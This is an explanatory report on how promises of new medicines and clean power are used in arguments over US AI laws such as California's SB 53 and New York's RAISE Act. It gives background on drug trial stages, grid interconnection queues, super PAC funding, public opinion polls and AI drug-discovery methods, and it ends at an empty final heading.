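# The promise of new drugs and clean energy in debates over AI law

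## What does a reader need to know about drugs, power grids and bills?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. Its opening statements list "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science" among AI's possible benefits, but its main duties concern catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers must publish how they manage this risk. The bill does not mention medicine again. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

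A benefit claim is a statement that AI has brought or will bring some social good, offered as a reason for or against a policy. Such claims are common on both sides of arguments about AI law. Some people argue that restrictions would keep new medicines from patients or slow the move to clean power, while others argue that careful rules protect the same benefits. The California Governor's Office made the second argument in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which presented the law as helping innovation as well as public safety. To judge either kind of claim, a reader needs to know something about how a drug reaches patients, how a power plant gets connected to the grid, and which parts of a law are legally binding.

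### From target to approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers choose a target and then screen or design molecules that affect it. The first promising molecule is rarely good enough, so chemists alter it, often many times, until it acts more strongly, lasts long enough in the body and does less harm elsewhere. Researchers then test it in animals to find toxic doses and set a starting dose for people. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, estimates that this non-clinical stage takes 31 months on average, including the time needed to get permission for human trials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator.

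Human trials then run in three phases, described in the FDA's public guide *Step 3*. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually in healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in patients. Phase II looks for side effects and early signs that the drug works, but in groups too small to show whether it does. Phase III is large enough to show whether patients benefit and to catch less common harms. Before applying to sell a drug, a developer normally needs data from two large controlled trials. The regulator may approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more studies, and it keeps monitoring the drug's safety once it is on sale.

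Most drug candidates fail along this path. The table compares Sertkaya and Berger's averages with those in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses a commercial database of trials from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | People per trial, FDA | Average length, Sertkaya and Berger | Share that moves on, Sertkaya and Berger | Share that moves on, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
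| Non-clinical | none | 31 months | 68% | no figure |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 28 months | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | 34 months | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 38 months | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | none | 16 months | 88% | 92% |

Multiplying the shares gives a drug entering phase I about a 12.5% chance of success on Sertkaya and Berger's figures and 6.7% on Norstella's. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods, since Norstella reports that the rate has fallen with each analysis. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed published studies going back to 1963 and found similarly low success rates, with between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials having failed. They attribute 77% of failures to biology, such as toxicity or lack of effect, and conclude that animal tests predict human responses poorly.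 Several of them work for groups that oppose animal testing, so their explanation calls for more caution than their count of failures.

Phase II, which first tests whether a drug helps people who are ill, has the lowest success rate in both sets of figures. News that AI has "found a drug" can mean very different things depending on the drug's stage. A candidate entering non-clinical work has about a one in twelve chance of reaching the market, while one under FDA review has a chance of around nine in ten.

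The stages in the table would take a little over twelve years if run one after another, but in practice they overlap. A company typically starts phase II about 17 months after starting phase I. With the overlaps that Sertkaya and Berger use, the total is just under ten years, about seven of them in human trials and review. A newer estimate is longer: according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data on them, clinical development alone took a median of ten years in 2025. Slow patient enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials held it up. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal...* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry did not change that year, although AI-enabled programmes at small companies did better in phase I.

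A faster search for molecules may matter because of its effect on costs, even though the search takes up only a small part of a drug's development time. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that non-clinical work is only 7% of what a company spends directly on one drug, but 40% of the total once they include the cost of failed drugs and of tying up capital for years.

### How a power system runs and grows

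On a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. If the gap grows too large, equipment disconnects to protect itself, and in the worst case a whole region loses power. Grid operators therefore estimate a day ahead how much electricity people will use in each hour, and how much the wind and sun will provide. They schedule power plants to cover the rest and correct the schedule as the hour approaches, a process called balancing. Because forecasts are never exact, operators also keep reserves, meaning plants or batteries that can change their output within seconds or minutes. A better wind forecast lets them hold less in reserve, which often means burning less gas.

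Grid planners estimate years ahead how much power will be needed, which plants will close and where power lines will overload, and then decide what to build. In much of the United States, though, private developers propose the new plants, and each plant has to go through a queue before it can connect to the grid.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explains how an interconnection queue works. A developer files a request with the grid operator or utility, whose engineers study what new equipment the grid would need to take the plant's power and who should pay for it. If the developer accepts the terms, they sign an interconnection agreement and construction can go ahead. Large users of power such as data centres also wait for connections, but the figures below count only power plants and storage.

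Capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the end of 2024, Rand and colleagues counted 2,290 GW in American queues, compared with about 1,320 GW in all existing power plants. By the end of 2025 the laboratory's count had fallen to 2,061 GW, as the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026. Solar, wind and storage made up about 85% of that. Most of the queued capacity will never be built, and paperwork is not the only obstacle. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and they had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% drop out even after signing an agreement. Capacity entering the queue has thus had about the same chance of success as a phase I drug on the more hopeful of the two estimates above, though for different reasons. Developers sometimes file requests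 speculatively, and a project also needs land, permits, equipment, lenders and a buyer for its power.

The wait has also grown. Rand and colleagues found that the typical time from request to operation rose from 22 months for plants that opened in 2008 to 55 months for those that opened in 2024. In the laboratory's newer figures, which cover only some regions, it is more than five years.

Grid operators have begun to change the process. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, paused its review of new requests in 2022 to clear a backlog. In August 2026 it accepted 715 projects, totaling more than 200 GW, into a new procedure that should take one to two years, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026).

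### Specialised and frontier models

Both fields use two broad kinds of AI, which AI laws often treat differently. A specialised model does one kind of task. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, which helps researchers see where a drug might attach. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models, like the best of those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. One such model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about proteins.

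Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "near the limit", and many of them base it on the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later rounds of training. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to reach it. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A protein predictor does not meet that definition, however much computation its makers use. A very large model trained on the whole of biology might be harder to classify.

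Other laws differ in scope. The EU's AI Act covers some systems because of how they are used, such as in hiring or medical devices, and covers some models because they are general-purpose.

### The parts of a bill

A bill is a proposal that binds nobody until the legislature passes it and, usually, a governor or president signs it. Many American AI bills open with findings, which are statements of why the legislature thinks the law is necessary. Findings impose no duties, but they can have a small effect on how a law is applied, because judges may consult them when the meaning of a duty is unclear, and a clause in SB 53 calls for courts to read it liberally in light of its purposes. European laws have recitals, which serve much the same purpose.

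A bill's definitions help determine who has to obey it. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which it defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A legislature could change which companies are covered by changing that figure or the computing threshold, without changing the duties themselves.

The operative provisions are the parts with legal force. They create duties, bans and penalties, and sometimes a new public body or programme. SB 53, for example, requires reports to the state on serious incidents and sets fines of up to a million dollars per violation. Exemptions exclude certain developers, uses or models from the law. Some have their own clause, but others are part of a definition and are easy to miss. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government.

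Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. SB 53 yields to federal law in its closing sections, and it overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject. Its future therefore depends partly on Congress, where two drafts from 2026 would displace state AI laws. One, from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The other, from Senate negotiators, would pair preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop the release of a dangerous model, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

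### Three questions for any benefit claim

A claim about AI's benefits may describe something that has happened, something under way, or a technical potential, meaning the saving that would follow if people widely adopted a technique. The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, equal to about 4% of global emissions from burning fuel in 2024. The agency adds that nothing currently ensures such adoption and that the real effect could be marginal.

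The promised benefit may not depend on the systems that the law covers. The agency's estimate includes uses such as software that adjusts a building's heating and tools that choose more efficient routes for vehicles. Specialised models can do this work, and a law with SB 53's definitions would not cover them. However, a frontier law might well cover a general-purpose model that plans laboratory experiments.

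Whether the law would delay the benefit depends on what its provisions require or allow. A duty to publish a report on the day of release takes some staff time, but a power to block the release could hold a model back for months. Even then, patients would get a medicine later only if its progress depended on the model. If a drug's phase III trial is short of volunteers, releasing a new model in March instead of June will not get the drug to pharmacies any sooner. The part of a benefit that a policy would change is called its marginal benefit, and it can be a small fraction of everything that AI might do for medicine or clean power.

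## Who invokes cures and clean power in AI policy, and to argue what?

Opponents and supporters of AI laws both talk about new medicines, often describing the benefit in nearly the same words, but they draw different conclusions from it. Most benefit claims in AI policy belong to one of four arguments, which the table lists along with the premises that speakers tend to leave unsaid. Here, "cures" means any large benefit, including clean power.

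| Use of the benefit claim | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| To oppose a law | AI is bringing cures or will bring them. The law would stop or slow this. The loss would be greater than the harm that the law prevents. | Legislators should reject the law. |
| To support careful rules | AI can bring cures, but also serious harm. People hold back from AI that they distrust. Rules would make AI safer and more trusted without slowing it much. | Legislators should pass the rules. |
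| To support funding or wider use | AI can bring cures. Without public help it will bring fewer, or bring them later. | Government should pay for AI or help it spread. |
| To answer the promise | Technology companies have made large promises before and caused harm. AI already harms some people. Hope of later cures does not excuse this. | Legislators should act on the harms now. |

### Cures as a reason to reject a law

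Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a federal ban on superintelligent AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded in a statement that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs" and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage. He called AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative".

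The tangible benefits in that comparison come from existing AI, but Castro objects that the bill would ban "future advances". The effect of those advances on medicine is a prediction, just as the risks are. The prediction may be right, but the argument holds only if more capable systems will produce medicines that existing systems and specialised models would not. The argument also assumes that the law would slow AI down, which is easy to accept when the law is a ban.

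That claim is harder to accept for a milder law, such as New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the state legislature passed in June 2025. The act would require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. It would also bar them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It applies to companies that have spent more than $100 million on computation to train advanced models, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, a repost of a CNBC report.

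The R Street Institute, seven other organisations and one individual urged New York legislators to reject the bill in a letter that R Street published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They objected to annual audits and to the possibility that developers would need approval before releasing a model. They wrote that New York's AI startups "are building models that help scientists accelerate drug discovery" and that the bill could slow the whole industry.

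A startup that trains a model for chemists has probably not spent $100 million on computation, so the bill would not apply to it. The argument therefore has to be that the bill would delay large developers' models and so hold back the startups that build on them for drug discovery. The signers mention tools that rely on underlying models, but they do not name a drug project that relies on a model the bill would cover. They also call the bill's benefits "speculative" and its harms "all too real", although nobody had yet had to comply with it.

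The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the boldest claim of this kind. Senator Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause in AI development, partly because a Stanford University team had made new viruses with the help of AI. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replied that these viruses attack bacteria and quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. Doctors might one day use them against infections that drugs no longer cure. Londoño concluded that a pause "will stop these sorts of breakthroughs from happening".

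The experiment is a good example of dual use, and both readings of it can be correct. A method for designing viruses that kill bacteria is medically promising, but it is also worrying because it could help people design other viruses. Londoño's conclusion depends on whether the work required the AI that a pause would stop, and Londoño does not say which system the Stanford team used. If the team did not need the next models from the three companies that Sanders wrote to, a pause at those companies would not have affected its work.

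### Cures as a reason for careful rules

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also started from AI's benefits but argued the opposite. In *What They Are Saying*, a press release issued in September 2025 while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, his staff credited AI with speeding up drug discovery and improving climate modelling and wildfire prediction. They also warned that more powerful models carry a growing risk of catastrophe, and presented the bill as a way to balance the benefits and the risk.

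Several supporters the office quoted added an argument about trust. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, said that to realise AI's promise "Americans need to know and trust that it's safe". The head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, went further, saying that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation.

Reed's argument works only if distrust is keeping people from useful AI and a law like SB 53 would reduce that distrust. The first condition is doubtful for drug discovery, because a patient who takes a pill seldom knows how chemists found the molecule and relies on the trials and the regulator in any case. Distrust matters more when a patient deals with AI directly, such as when a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

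The second condition is also uncertain. Wiener's office offered testimonials and an analogy with self-driving cars. One former engineer said transparency had made that industry safer, but this doesn't show that passengers trusted the cars more. Americans may not have much faith in a new law either. Good Morning America reported a Pew survey in which 67% doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively.

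Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, makes a case for regulation that does not rely on trust. He told CNBC that the same pathways that might let AI cure diseases could let it build a biological weapon, so "you just want to be managing the risk". His argument assumes that the promising models and the dangerous ones are the same or closely related, and that rules can reduce the danger while leaving most medical use alone. If cures come mainly from specialised models that the law does not cover, the rules will hinder medicine little, but the promise of cures is then no longer much of a reason to value the models that the law does cover.

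### Cures as a reason for public support

SB 53 also commits California to an industrial policy by setting up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Wiener's office presented the cluster as part of the same bargain. A legislator can cite AI's promised benefits to justify both imposing duties on large developers and helping small ones.

Two Pennsylvania state senators have argued for support with fewer conditions. *PA Senate Communications and Technology, Institutional Sustainability and Innovation Committees*, the Pennsylvania Senate Communications & Technology Committee's account of a joint hearing on AI in biotechnology, quotes Senator Tracy Pennycuick as saying that researchers can now model and test in "a fraction of the time" what once took years in the laboratory. Senator Frank Farry wanted a policy framework that would make the state a national leader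 in the field. Both also spoke of safety and protecting the public. The state has roughly 3,000 life science companies, with a direct economic impact of $61 billion.

This argument succeeds only if public help produces something that companies would not have produced anyway, and if AI speeds up a step that holds medicines back. Pennycuick's example concerns laboratory work, which comes before some seven years of human trials and review. The case for state leadership is separate and rests mostly on jobs and investment, since a medicine discovered in New Jersey works equally well in Pennsylvania.

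Energy fits the argument for public support better. The emissions cut that the International Energy Agency estimates depends on wide adoption of the software, so a government that wants the cut has a reason to promote it. Yet the statements described so far hardly mention clean power. Castro, Londoño and the signers of the New York letter all mention medicine but not clean power. Wiener's office comes closest, with climate modelling. Perhaps speakers avoid the subject because AI uses so much electricity.

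### The reply that promises excuse present harms

At a US Senate hearing in November 2023, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts acknowledged the hope that AI would cure disease, then added, "But we have heard grand promises from big tech before." He recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had compared social media to the printing press, and he blamed the industry for harming teenagers' mental health (Senate HELP Committee, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, 2024).

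Christine Huberty, a lawyer who helps older people in Wisconsin, gave the hearing an example of present harm. Her client Jim, 81, was recovering from pneumonia while undergoing chemotherapy, and his doctors prescribed at least 30 days in a nursing facility. His insurer used an algorithm that predicted a stay of 14.2 to 17.8 days, and denied further coverage on day 16. Jim went home on day 25 because he feared the cost, although he could not climb the three stairs to his door. His family appealed twice and eventually won. Huberty's agency used to see one or two such denials a year, but by 2023 it saw one or two a week.

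The history Markey cites is a good reason to check technology companies' promises, but it cannot show that this one is false. His argument also works only if the hope of cures is delaying action on harms like Jim's. Such a delay would be hard to defend, because an algorithm that predicts nursing stays plays no part in finding drugs, and a legislature could restrict it without losing any medicines. For the same reason, Jim's case is not evidence against using AI to look for new drugs.

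Enthusiasm for AI and concern about its risks overlapped at the hearing. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, the subcommittee's senior Republican, hoped for new cures and warned against destroying innovation, but said his biggest concern was that AI could help bioterrorists. Markey promoted a bill on the same danger.

### What one drug company told legislators

The Pennsylvania hearing took place on 22 January 2026 at a site owned by the drug company Merck. The agenda, the Pennsylvania Senate Communications & Technology Committee's *Joint public hearing on how artificial intelligence is transforming PA's biotech sector* (2026), lists nine witnesses. Two were academics, and seven came from a trade association, new ventures and established companies. The seven included Nevada Heft, a director of compliance in Merck's global policy office.

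In a few slides of talking points, *AI in Life Sciences & Pharma* (2025), Merck makes six main claims about the benefits of AI and gives no source for any of them.

- **Faster, cheaper cures.** AI can analyse large amounts of data and generate designs for molecules. Merck gives no figure for how much faster or cheaper this makes a finished medicine.
- **Use at the FDA.** Hundreds of submissions a year now contain AI or machine learning. A company might use AI to design a molecule or merely to sort trial data, and Merck's count does not distinguish between them.
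- **DSP-1181.** This AI-designed molecule entered human testing in 2020. Merck leaves out that it did not go on to become a medicine.
- **Rentosertib.** The FDA gave this AI-discovered treatment an orphan drug designation in 2023. Such a designation offers incentives to develop treatments for rare diseases. It is not an approval, and a drug can have one without anybody having shown that it works.
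- **AlphaFold.** Merck credits it with having "solved" the structures of essentially all human proteins. AlphaFold predicts structures, and it is much less certain of some than of others.
- **Savings.** AI could save "around $50-70 billion a year" in American drug research. Merck attributes this to unnamed analysts, without a date or a method, and goes on to promise lower costs to patients. A company that spends less on research does not have to charge less for its drugs.

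A legislator who relied on the slides would not learn that about nine in ten drugs entering human trials fail. The slides name two drugs and mention only a success for each, one starting trials and the other receiving a designation. They do not include an outcome for either.

Merck used these claims to argue for certain kinds of regulation, not to oppose regulation as such. It asked legislators to require disclosure when AI is used in patient care, human control of final decisions, checks for bias, and testing of high-risk systems. It also warned against rigid categories, costly compliance, conflicting state laws, and bans prompted by isolated events. These requests are reasonable, but they would place most of the new duties on hospitals, insurers and makers of diagnostic tools, and few on a company searching for molecules. The drug examples do not support any particular request, because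 Merck never says which rule would have delayed which drug.

### Who pays for the message

Merck spoke in its own name, but other interests work through political groups. Leading the Future, a super PAC, is among the best funded. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Fortune (2025) reported that the group and its network launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support friendly candidates in both parties. The group's founders promised to oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", stifle innovation or help China.

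The super PAC itself had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and four people gave about 99% of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the wider network has raised more than $140 million, according to its leaders. One affiliate, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to disclose its donors, according to the tracking site Citation Needed. Leading the Future gave the group $5 million in 2025, NOTUS reported.

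The group does not always campaign on AI's benefits. In November 2025 its leaders said they would spend millions of dollars to keep Bores out of Congress because of the RAISE Act. They told CNBC that state laws would slow American progress and let China win the race for AI, but did not mention medicine.

People who favour regulation have interests too. Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and Wiener's office named them without saying who funds them. One supporter the office quoted runs a platform for companies that build AI agents, and saw the law's approach as an opportunity for that business. Researchers and campaigners who work on AI risk can expect more attention, and perhaps more funding, when legislators take the risk seriously. Bores used the super PAC's attack to raise money for his campaign.

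AI companies can also gain from rules. Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn developers' voluntary commitments into duties and so "establish a level playing field". A company that already pays for safety testing benefits when its rivals must pay too, and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. Such interests are a reason to look for what a speaker has left out, whether the speaker is Merck or a sponsor of SB 53, but they don't make a claim about cures or catastrophes false.

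### Whether the promise persuades

Americans are fairly open to AI in drug research. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) asked how much of a role AI "should play" in ten areas. Of the 2,505 adults who answered about developing new medicines, 31% said a big role, 35% a small role and 18% none at all. Only weather forecasting and two kinds of fraud detection had more support for a big role. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a national poll by Quinnipiac University two months earlier, found much wariness about AI, but medical advances stood out as a benefit that the public saw.

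But few people bring up medicine unprompted. A quarter of adults in the Pew survey rated AI's benefits for society as high or very high. When Pew asked 687 of them for the main reason, 13%, equivalent to roughly 3% of all adults, mentioned health, medicine or scientific research, while 41% mentioned efficiency. Pew also asked about a concern similar to the harm from delay, that people will miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. Only 21% were extremely or very concerned about this, compared with 51% who worried that people would become less able to do things on their own.

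People are less enthusiastic about AI in their own care. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 about uses such as diagnosis and treatment. Thirty-seven percent expected better health outcomes, 36% expected worse, and 26% expected little difference. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with such uses in their own care. Opinion changed most among adults under 30, with the share expecting worse outcomes rising from 29% in 2022 to 45%. Fifty-five percent of upper-income adults expected better outcomes, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. A speaker who promises "AI in medicine" may mean new drugs, while listeners think of AI diagnosing or treating them.

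There is less evidence on energy. None of Pew's ten areas concerned electricity or emissions. The closest was weather forecasting, where 35% favoured a big role for AI and 39% a small one. Polling does cover the data centres that house AI, and about two-thirds of Americans oppose new ones in the United States, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

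The public is hopeful about science but does not want faster AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had earlier found a similar result, with 63% saying "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but wanted to slow AI's development, though not to stop it.

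General opinion is negative too, however pollsters phrase the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data, using only surveys that recruited people at random. The table shows four of them. The Annenberg figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

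| Survey, 2026 | Adults | What people chose between | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | AI will do more good or more harm | 34% | 55% |
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg, June and July | 1,320 | Positive or negative impact on the country in ten years | 17% | 42% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% |

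Gallup and Bentley University conducted the fifth survey, of 3,270 adults, in May. Only 9% answered positively, and again more answered negatively. Wording clearly matters, since many people choose a middle option when they have one, which shrinks the positive share. But Pew has offered the same three answers since 2021, when 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the decline in enthusiasm in its surveys.

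In one contrary poll, conducted by HarrisX in July, 56% of 2,011 registered voters had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Polling voters instead of all adults does not explain the difference, because in an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters a few months earlier, 26% had a favourable view and 46% a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026).

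Distrust of the companies may explain why the medical promise does not count for more. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of respondents said AI companies are trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances. But 78% said the companies want more power for themselves, and 78% said they want to replace workers, so many people evidently believe both the good and the bad. Good Morning America reported a CNN poll in which 69% trusted AI developers only a little or not at all to do what is best for users.

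These surveys measure opinions, but measuring persuasion takes an experiment. A researcher would show one random group an argument about cures, another an argument about jobs or China, and a control group no argument, then ask all of them about the same bill. None of the surveys above did this. Pew asked the two halves of its 2025 sample different questions but did not give them different arguments.

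Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, came somewhat closer by asking people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. By 2026, more people chose the risk statement in four of five age groups, while those aged 25 to 34 preferred the benefit statement by 57% to 37%. Because respondents weighed both statements together, their answers do not show how much either one changed their views, or whether a promise of cures would persuade them more than a promise of cheaper goods.

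## How does AI speed up the search for a drug?

In its slides, Merck promised legislators faster cures but didn't say how much faster. Companies that specialise in finding drugs with AI do publish numbers. Recursion, an American company, said on its February 2026 earnings call that it takes 17 months to do work that takes its industry 42. That work comes before human trials and involves several kinds of software. Most are specialised models, although Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Anthropic and OpenAI have entered biotech too.

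### Choosing a target

A well-made molecule will not help patients if it targets the wrong protein. To choose a target, researchers give a model data on patients' genes and on which genes are active in healthy and diseased cells. The model then ranks the proteins that seem to drive the disease. Insilico Medicine, a company built around such models, used one to pick a protein called TNIK as the target for a drug against scarring, according to the review *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science*. The drug is called rentosertib.

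Recursion relies more on experiments with cells. Its researchers disable a gene or add a chemical, record how the cells change, and use a model to look for changes that might counteract a disease. This method led the company to try a known type of cancer drug against an inherited disease that causes hundreds of polyps in the bowel.

The typical error at this step is to mistake an effect of the disease for a cause. A gene may be unusually active in diseased tissue because the disease has disturbed it, in which case blocking its protein achieves nothing. More data will not necessarily help. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that results from one cell type often say little about another, and that two laboratories can get different results from what looks like the same experiment. According to Shaywitz, Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, thinks the field has become good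 at making drugs that fit their targets but often chooses the wrong targets.

### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, folded into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape, so chemists want to know what the pocket looks like. Laboratories can find out with X-rays or electron microscopes, but Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that this takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more per protein. Since the 1970s, researchers have solved about 130,000 different structures this way, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know.

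AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2020, needs only a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its three-dimensional structure. It learned from structures that laboratories had already solved, and it compares the protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 gives each part of the predicted structure a confidence score out of 100. A public database now holds more than 200 million of these predictions.

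Proteins move, but AlphaFold mostly predicts a single still shape, so a pocket that can open may look closed. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, add that AlphaFold has trouble with proteins embedded in cell membranes, which about half of today's drugs target. It also misplaces between 7% and 20% of side chains, the small groups that stick out from the main chain and often touch the drug.

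How much a predicted protein structure helps depends on the task. In one search for molecules that activate a protein called TAAR1, researchers used an AlphaFold structure to choose 30 compounds, and 18 of them worked, compared with 7 of the 32 chosen using an older way of modelling the protein. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, the review that describes this search, also says that AlphaFold 2 structures are no better than older models for working out exactly how a molecule sits in a protein's pocket, and worse than structures measured in a laboratory. A chemist might therefore use a predicted structure to find a first molecule, but still want to measure the structure in a laboratory before improving that molecule.

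AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts how a protein and a drug molecule fit together. Older programs need a user to specify a rigid pocket in the protein first. For single proteins, AlphaFold 3 is only slightly better than its predecessor, according to *Transforming the Landscape of Drug Innovation in AI Era*.

### Designing molecules and calculating how tightly they bind

Once chemists have found a pocket in the target protein, a generative model can use the pocket's shape and a list of desired properties to propose thousands of new molecules to fill it. A second model scores the molecules so that chemists make only the best few. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oncology* describes a liver cancer project in which Insilico's software chose the target, AlphaFold predicted its structure and a generative model proposed about 9,000 molecules. Chemists made seven, and one was active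 in liver cancer cells. The process took about 30 days from the start of design.

The scoring model is a common source of error. If it overrates some odd chemical feature, a generator that tries thousands of structures is likely to find that feature and use it repeatedly. Some designs are also very hard to make, and even a molecule that binds is far from being a drug. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some protein, while only thousands of drugs are on the market.

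Chemists can also calculate binding from physics. A molecular dynamics program works out the forces between atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats this millions of times, which shows how the protein flexes. A more demanding method, free energy perturbation, gradually turns one molecule into a similar one inside the simulated pocket and adds up the change in energy. This estimates how much more tightly or loosely the second molecule binds.

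The binding energy is ΔG = RT ln K, where R is a physical constant, T is the temperature and K is the drug concentration at which half the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. Because of the logarithm, an error of only 1.4 kilocalories per mole at room temperature makes K wrong by a factor of ten. A chemist could then discard a good molecule or spend weeks making a poor one.

The calculations are also slow, so companies train models to imitate them. Recursion told investors on a 2025 call that its predictions were approaching the quality of free energy perturbation with about a thousandth of the computing. Dubach (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that IsoDDE, a system from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, does better than the physics-based methods.

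Recursion's work on PI3Kα, a protein that drives some cancers, shows how the tools are used together. Existing drugs also act on the healthy form of the protein, which causes side effects such as high blood sugar. Recursion started with experimental X-ray structures and simulated the protein's movement, which revealed a new pocket. Generative models designed molecules for that pocket, and chemists made 242 compounds in 13 rounds over ten months. The chosen molecule shrank tumours in preclinical tests but had not entered human trials when the company described it.

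### Predicting absorption and harm

A molecule can bind well to its target and still fail because it doesn't get from the gut into the blood, or because it damages the liver. Models estimate such properties from the molecule's structure, using laboratory results for earlier compounds. Recursion says it used its software to help a cancer drug cross the gut wall and to keep another from interacting with a liver enzyme. Chemists have long used computers for such predictions, so not all of the saving is new.

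These models are least reliable for molecules unlike those they were trained on, and they can miss harms that appear only in a whole body. A developer still has to run safety studies before a trial, and the consultancy EY expects the variety of those experiments to limit how much AI can save on them.

Catching bad molecules early could still be valuable. In a chapter for the OECD, Szalay calculates that cutting the failure rate at each step of discovery by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve a project's total cost. But in that example, the share of projects surviving each step rises only from 70% to 76%, so it would take eight or nine steps to double the share that survives them all.

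### Choosing the next experiment

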